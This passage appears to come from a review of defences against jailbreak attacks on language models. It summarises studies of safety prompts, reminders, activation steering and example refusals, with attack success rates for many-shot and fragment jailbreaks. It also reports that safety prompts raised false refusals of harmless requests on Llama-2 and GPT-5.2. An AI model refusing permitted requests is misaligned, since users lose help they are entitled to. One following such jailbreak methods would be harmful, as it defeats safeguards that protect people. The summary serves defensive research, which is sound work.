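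Other reversals under attack are smaller. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a defence that pushes a model's activations towards refusal raised attack success from 97.5% to 100.0%. The paper's confidence intervals imply 200 prompts, so the difference is five replies. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 59 small models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, safety reminders slightly raised attack success in the MobileLLaMA family, which already had poor safety. In the more robust families, reminders cut attack success to between 54% and 86% of its original level.

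### Where the same defences helped

Most tests of these defences found improvements. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three safety prompts on eight models. Compliance with harmful requests fell in 21 of the 24 comparisons and stayed at zero in the other three. The prompts moved the models' activations towards refusal for both harmful and harmless requests, without making the two easier to tell apart. This shift should cause more false refusals, not more harmful answers, and Llama-2's false refusal rate rose from 4% to between 10% and 21%.

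Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that example refusals and the safety-first prompt both lowered attack success in every test on four models, though often only slightly. The position of the example refusal made a large difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that fills the prompt with harmful questions and answers succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with a refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with one in the middle and 4.2% with one after the user's request. The paper gives inconsistent attack lengths for some of its undefended rates, so the exact reductions are uncertain, but it compared the three positions at the same attack length.

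Matching the examples to the attack can also help. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), four matched examples cut the average attack success rate to below 10% across Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral models.

Newer models also tend to benefit from safety instructions. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a prompt about how to refuse lowered a Qwen3.5 model's compliance with altered harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that warnings reduced attack success for most of the AI agents it tested, but not for every model and type of risk. A safety prompt that Fu and colleagues added against their fragment attack made all three models they tested safer. It also raised false refusals from 4.7% to 11.7% on gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% on GPT-5.2.
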